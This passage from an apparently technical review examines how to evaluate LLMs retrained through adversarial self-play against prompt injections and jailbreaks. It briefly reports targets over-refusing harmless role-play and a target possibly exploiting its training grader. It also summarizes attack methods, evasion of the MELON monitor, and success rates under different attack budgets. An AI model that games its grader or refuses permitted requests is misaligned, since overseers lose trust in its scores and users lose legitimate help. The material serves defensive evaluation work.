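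A steady success rate is weak evidence of an equilibrium. When MAGIC's attacks stopped improving, Wen, He and colleagues took this as a sign that the game had reached equilibrium. The attacker could also have run out of successes to learn from. If so, a stronger attacker, or the same one restarted, might still find many successful attacks.

### Old attacks and shared graders

Safety Self-Play deals with forgetting by keeping a pool of failures. If the attacker scores poorly on a goal, the goal goes into the pool, and if the target handles an attack badly, the attack does. The system then replays the items with the highest values of

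$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often the system has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors items that the model still handles badly, and the second favors items that it has rarely practiced. Without replay, TAP's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.4% to 5.2%.

However, an attack leaves the pool as soon as the target handles it well. If the target later becomes vulnerable to that attack again, the weakness goes unnoticed unless the attacker rediscovers it. Rerunning a sample of old attacks, as when retraining in rounds, would reveal the weakness.

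When one grader scores both sides, neither side can correct the grader's mistakes. Suppose an attack hides its purpose so well that the grader labels the prompt harmless and also fails to recognize the harmful response. Under Self-RedTeam's reward, the target then gets full marks for answering, while the attacker gets the lowest possible game reward and learns to avoid a trick that works. Self-play would train the target to fail on such prompts even as its safety scores improved.

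In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues try to improve the grader during training, using majority votes among several other models as labels. On a test set with three categories of response, the 4-billion-parameter grader's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2%, and the 14-billion-parameter grader's rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. They warn that a closed loop can amplify a grader's errors.

Some evidence suggests that the measured gains are more than grading errors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a target with one guard model, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with another, WildGuard. This target did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with WildGuard. If the gains had come from exploiting the training grader, switching graders should have made the results worse.

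The size of a gain can depend on the test. On unmodified harmful requests from HarmBench, MAGIC reduced the failure rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 25.0% to 1.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training reward. In a separate test on unmodified HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The target may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Self-RedTeam's target, which was trained with WildGuard, showed a similar gap. Its failure rate was 4.7% in the first test and 19.4% in the second.

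Independent replications are rare, and the only one available for Self-RedTeam got a lower result than the original. Self-RedTeam's developers report that their Llama-3.1-8B target answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code and measured 72.8%, though they used a different judge.

GPT-Red would be much harder to replicate. Its environments come from OpenAI's training tasks, its opponents included versions of OpenAI's production models, and few other organizations could use as much compute on a single safety experiment. Outsiders can test OpenAI's claims about frozen attackers and single targets on smaller models, as academic work has partly done, but they can't check whether the effects hold at full scale.

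## Testing whether the retrained model is safer

The easiest measurement to make after retraining is the training attacker's success rate against the new model. If it falls from 60% to 5%, the model may be safer. But the model may have only learned that attacker's patterns, such as an opening it often uses, and still be vulnerable to other attackers. Or the attacker may no longer find any successes to learn from, even though working attacks exist.

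Attacker training often stalls. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defense for agents and also reports an attempt to test it with PISmith, the method for training attackers on rare successes. In most configurations, the attacker's reward stayed at zero. The paper doesn't count this in the defense's favor, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". That caution is justified, since PISmith also scored 0% against GPT-5.6 Luna until the curriculum from Yin and colleagues raised that to 94% of cases within ten attempts.

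Five further tests give better evidence: replaying attacks, using different kinds of attackers, training a new attacker against the retrained model, having people attack it, and giving it ordinary tasks.

### Replayed attacks

Rerunning stored attacks is an easy way to check for forgetting, but the old model should be tested on the same attacks. An attack is usually stored after it succeeds once, so the collection can include attacks that work only 30% of the time. Those will fail in 70% of replays even if the model hasn't changed. Without the old model's replay score for comparison, these failures look like an improvement from retraining.

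A perfect score on replayed attacks shows little more than that those attacks no longer work. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, scores 1.000 out of 1 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) against known injections that arrive through connected services such as email, but GPT-Red could still attack it successfully.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed sets of attacks. For each defense, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work (gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers) and adapted it to that defense. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For example, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded 2% of the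 time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, while evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defense works. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search had a 76% success rate against MELON when the attacker model was not told how MELON works, and 95% when it was told and could write injections that took effect only in the first run.

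Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that working attacks exist but don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would find one.

### Attackers of a different kind

If a target has merely learned one attacker's habits, an attacker that works differently should expose it. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) tested eight attacks on several models, including three with special training against jailbreaks. The table gives four of the attacks, with the share of harmful requests on which each succeeded, using 512 samples per request:

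| Target | Best-of-N | A version of GCG | PAIR | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 87% | 68% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 55% | 7% | 25% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0% | 48% | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 5% | 45% | 100% |

A developer who tested only with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request, would conclude that the last two models were perfectly safe and that circuit breakers were the weakest of the three defenses. Testing only with GCG would make circuit breakers look far better than latent adversarial training. IHO, the strongest of the eight attacks, broke all three defenses on every request. StrongREJECT graded the responses, and 512 samples give it many chances to misclassify empty compliance as harmful, so IHO's perfect scores may be somewhat too high.

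Protection can also carry over from one kind of attack to another. *CHASE* trained a target on rewrites from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning without templates, and reports broader robustness than from the same training on PAIR attacks. But the target also began to refuse harmless requests framed as fiction, role-play or games. Many jailbreaks use those framings, so some of the transfer may come from the target refusing all such requests, harmful or not.

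### Reading a cross-attack table

A cross-attack table sets each attacker against each version of the target. Suppose a developer retrains two copies of an agent, one on attacks from attacker A and the other on attacks from attacker B. Attacker C, a search method, supplied no training data. The developer also trains a separate new attacker against each version. These invented figures are the shares of scenarios that each attacker breaks within 50 attempts, followed by the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes:

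| Version of the agent | A | B | C | New attacker | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Retrained on A's attacks | 4% | 45% | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| Retrained on B's attacks | 20% | 6% | 18% | 35% | 78% |

The two best results, 4% and 6%, are the least informative, because each comes from testing a version against the attacker it trained on. The rest of the second row shows that the first copy learned to resist A but little else. Averaging across A, B and C would hide this, since the first copy's average is 30% with A included and 43% without it.

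C gives the fairest comparison between the two copies (40% against 18%) because neither trained on its attacks. The new attacker is the closest to a determined adversary, and the first copy does hardly better against it than the original does.

B's attacks therefore made better training data, but the second copy's completion rate on ordinary tasks is 12 percentage points lower. It may be resisting some attacks by stopping whenever a document looks odd. The developer would have to read the failed tasks to find out.

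If an attacker scores near zero against both the original and the retrained model, its column can't show any improvement. The table should therefore include only attackers that succeed against at least one target.

### A new attacker trained against the new model

Training an attacker against the retrained model takes more compute than the tests above, but it is the only automated test in which the attacker's parameters adapt to the model's new behavior. The 99.7% defense rate from Active Attacks was measured with fixed attacks, which can't adapt this way.

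To avoid a stall, the new attacker can start from one already trained against similar models. Yin and colleagues took an attacker they had trained against models up to GPT-5.6 Terra and tested it on a Qwen model with SecOPD, a defense designed to resist adaptive injections. A standard injection succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, and an untrained attacker in none. The trained attacker succeeded in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts, before any training against the Qwen model.

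The same approach can measure a real but partial improvement. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.3 resisted injections better than version 1.2. A standard injection failed against both versions, so it could not have detected a difference.

| Attacker | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard injection, one attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Trained up to GPT-5.6 Terra, ten attempts | 35.5% | 22.0% |
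| Trained further on Muse Spark 1.2, ten attempts | 82.3% | 73.9% |

The drop in the last row could be partly because the attacker had specialized in the old version. But the Terra attacker, which hadn't trained on either version, also did worse against the new one. Meta's model did improve, though it still failed in most cases against the stronger attacker.

### Human attackers

Human attackers try things that no training procedure has rewarded. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports an online competition in which more than 500 participants collectively broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defenses, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

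Automated attackers have since outperformed people on some tests. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Replaying old human attacks is a much weaker test than inviting people to attack the new model. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition, but participants wrote those attacks for earlier models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Claude Opus 4.8 live in 129 web environments that were kept out of training.

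### Ordinary tasks, with and without attacks

A model that refuses everything passes all four tests above. The fifth test therefore measures how often the model finishes legitimate work, with and without an injection in the material it reads, as He and colleagues did for RETA. For a chatbot, the legitimate work should include harmless questions that resemble jailbreaks.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports both rates. GPT-4o-mini finished 77.5% of tasks without an injection and 62.6% with one. *INFUSE* also reports that attacks succeeded in only 3.2% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of those runs short, which left the agent less time to do anything harmful or useful.

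### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then ran several of these tests. The main ones for indirect injections were:

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weakest half | GPT-Red | Harder attacks | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, depending on the test |
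| Datasets kept out of training, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | Tasks and scenarios | Within the same range |
| Live exercise on the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | Scenarios, and attacks adapted to the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replay of the competition's human attacks | People | Attackers and scenarios | No real successes |

The grader counted one success in the human replay, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake.

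The first three tests use the same attacker as training, GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of known attacks, since it also resisted many stronger ones on unfamiliar tasks. But because the attacker is the same, these tests can't show how much of that resistance depends on recognizing GPT-Red's style. The human replay uses different attackers, but those people had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

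The live exercise is the most demanding of the four, because GPT-Red could revise each attack after testing it. But GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the exercise did not test the retrained model against a new attacker trained to attack it.

The 4% also can't be compared directly with the first two rows, where up to half of the attacks succeeded, because the tests count different things. OpenAI chose the attacks in the first row for their strength. In the live exercise, the rate is successful attacks divided by all queries to the target, so every weak early draft lowers it. If GPT-Red made 25 queries in each scenario, a rate of 4% could mean that it broke every scenario once, or that it broke 4% of them on every query. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so it can't serve as the "before" figure.

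The attacker from Yin and colleagues, which did train against Luna and Terra, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, supplies part of what was missing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for each model:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | 3.32% | 2.94% |
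| Attacker from Yin and colleagues, trained on both models | 18.3% | 69.6% |

Luna is slightly more robust than Terra by OpenAI's numbers, but far less robust against an attacker that had trained on both. The two rows use different scenarios, and Yin and colleagues set the models to medium reasoning while Wallace and colleagues used high, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison shows that a low success rate for the attacker that supplied the training data can be a poor guide to robustness against other attackers. Yin and colleagues did not include Sol, the flagship model, in their main tests.

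For direct injections, the largest gain was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the target's reasoning. Resistance to them rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The attacks came from an attacker OpenAI had trained, which had specialized in them. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, however, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which fits with GPT-Red's lighter training on jailbreaks.

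OpenAI also tested ordinary abilities and over-refusal. Its July 2026 announcement reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but gives no figures.

### Robustness depends on the attacker's budget

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%, so nobody can calculate the result for a hundred attempts from the result for one.

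*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied larger attack budgets. Each of its 100 scenarios gives an agent tools from two unrelated areas, such as tutoring and health tracking. The user's task needs only one area, and the injection succeeds only if the agent calls a specific tool from the other area with almost exactly the right details. The injected actions are mostly harmless, which separates a model's ability to ignore stray instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous.

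The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a strategy from a shared collection, and each agent can test up to 20 injections on the target, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. An injection earns partial credit for triggering the right tool with the wrong details. The agents can look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for each other.

The table shows the share of scenarios that each target resisted:

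| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

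Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score against either of the weaker attackers. Against a copy of itself, it resisted 87% of the attacks at 150 queries and 66% at the full budget of 320. The attackers broke 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and another 21 with the remaining 170, so a test that stopped at 150 would have missed most of the failures. The attack success rate was not leveling off when the budget ran out, so a longer test would probably find more.

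The attack budget also includes what attackers can reuse from earlier scenarios, not just the number of queries per scenario. In one comparison, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies. The target resisted 35% of the time when each scenario started from nothing, but only 5% when the attackers could save successful strategies for later scenarios. Access to the target's reasoning also matters. When attackers could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, even Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 8% of the scenarios against it.

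These figures probably overstate the danger to users of a deployed product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters and other defenses around the Gemini models, and an agent may be less likely to follow an injected instruction to do something harmful. With 100 scenarios, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 87% figure and 9 for the 66% figure.

### What a report should state

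Developers have differed widely in what they publish. VentureBeat compared disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave attack success rates for each setting in which the model works, and for 1 to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google reported only improvements over its earlier models.

A report should also state whether safeguards outside the model were on. In coding tasks, these safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. Both figures are useful, since the first describes the model alone and the second describes the product people use.

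A reader needs six kinds of figure to interpret a claim that retraining made a model safer. The examples are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The grader and its audited error | Code checks the agent's actions. Reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 sampled successes and found 1 missed success among 100 sampled failures. |
| The attacker's budget | 200 queries in each scenario, with the target's reasoning hidden. The attacker keeps its notes from one scenario to the next. |
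| The unit of success | 2.1% of 60,000 attempts succeeded, and 54 of 300 scenarios (18%) had at least one success. |
| Coverage | The successes used 12 of 34 listed techniques. Tests covered email, web pages and code, with separate results for each. |
| Held-out attackers | Two search methods, a new attacker trained against this model, and 20 people, with separate results for each. None supplied training data. |
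| Ordinary tasks | Without attacks, the agent finished 88% of tasks, down from 90% before retraining. With attacks present, it finished 81%, up from 70%. |
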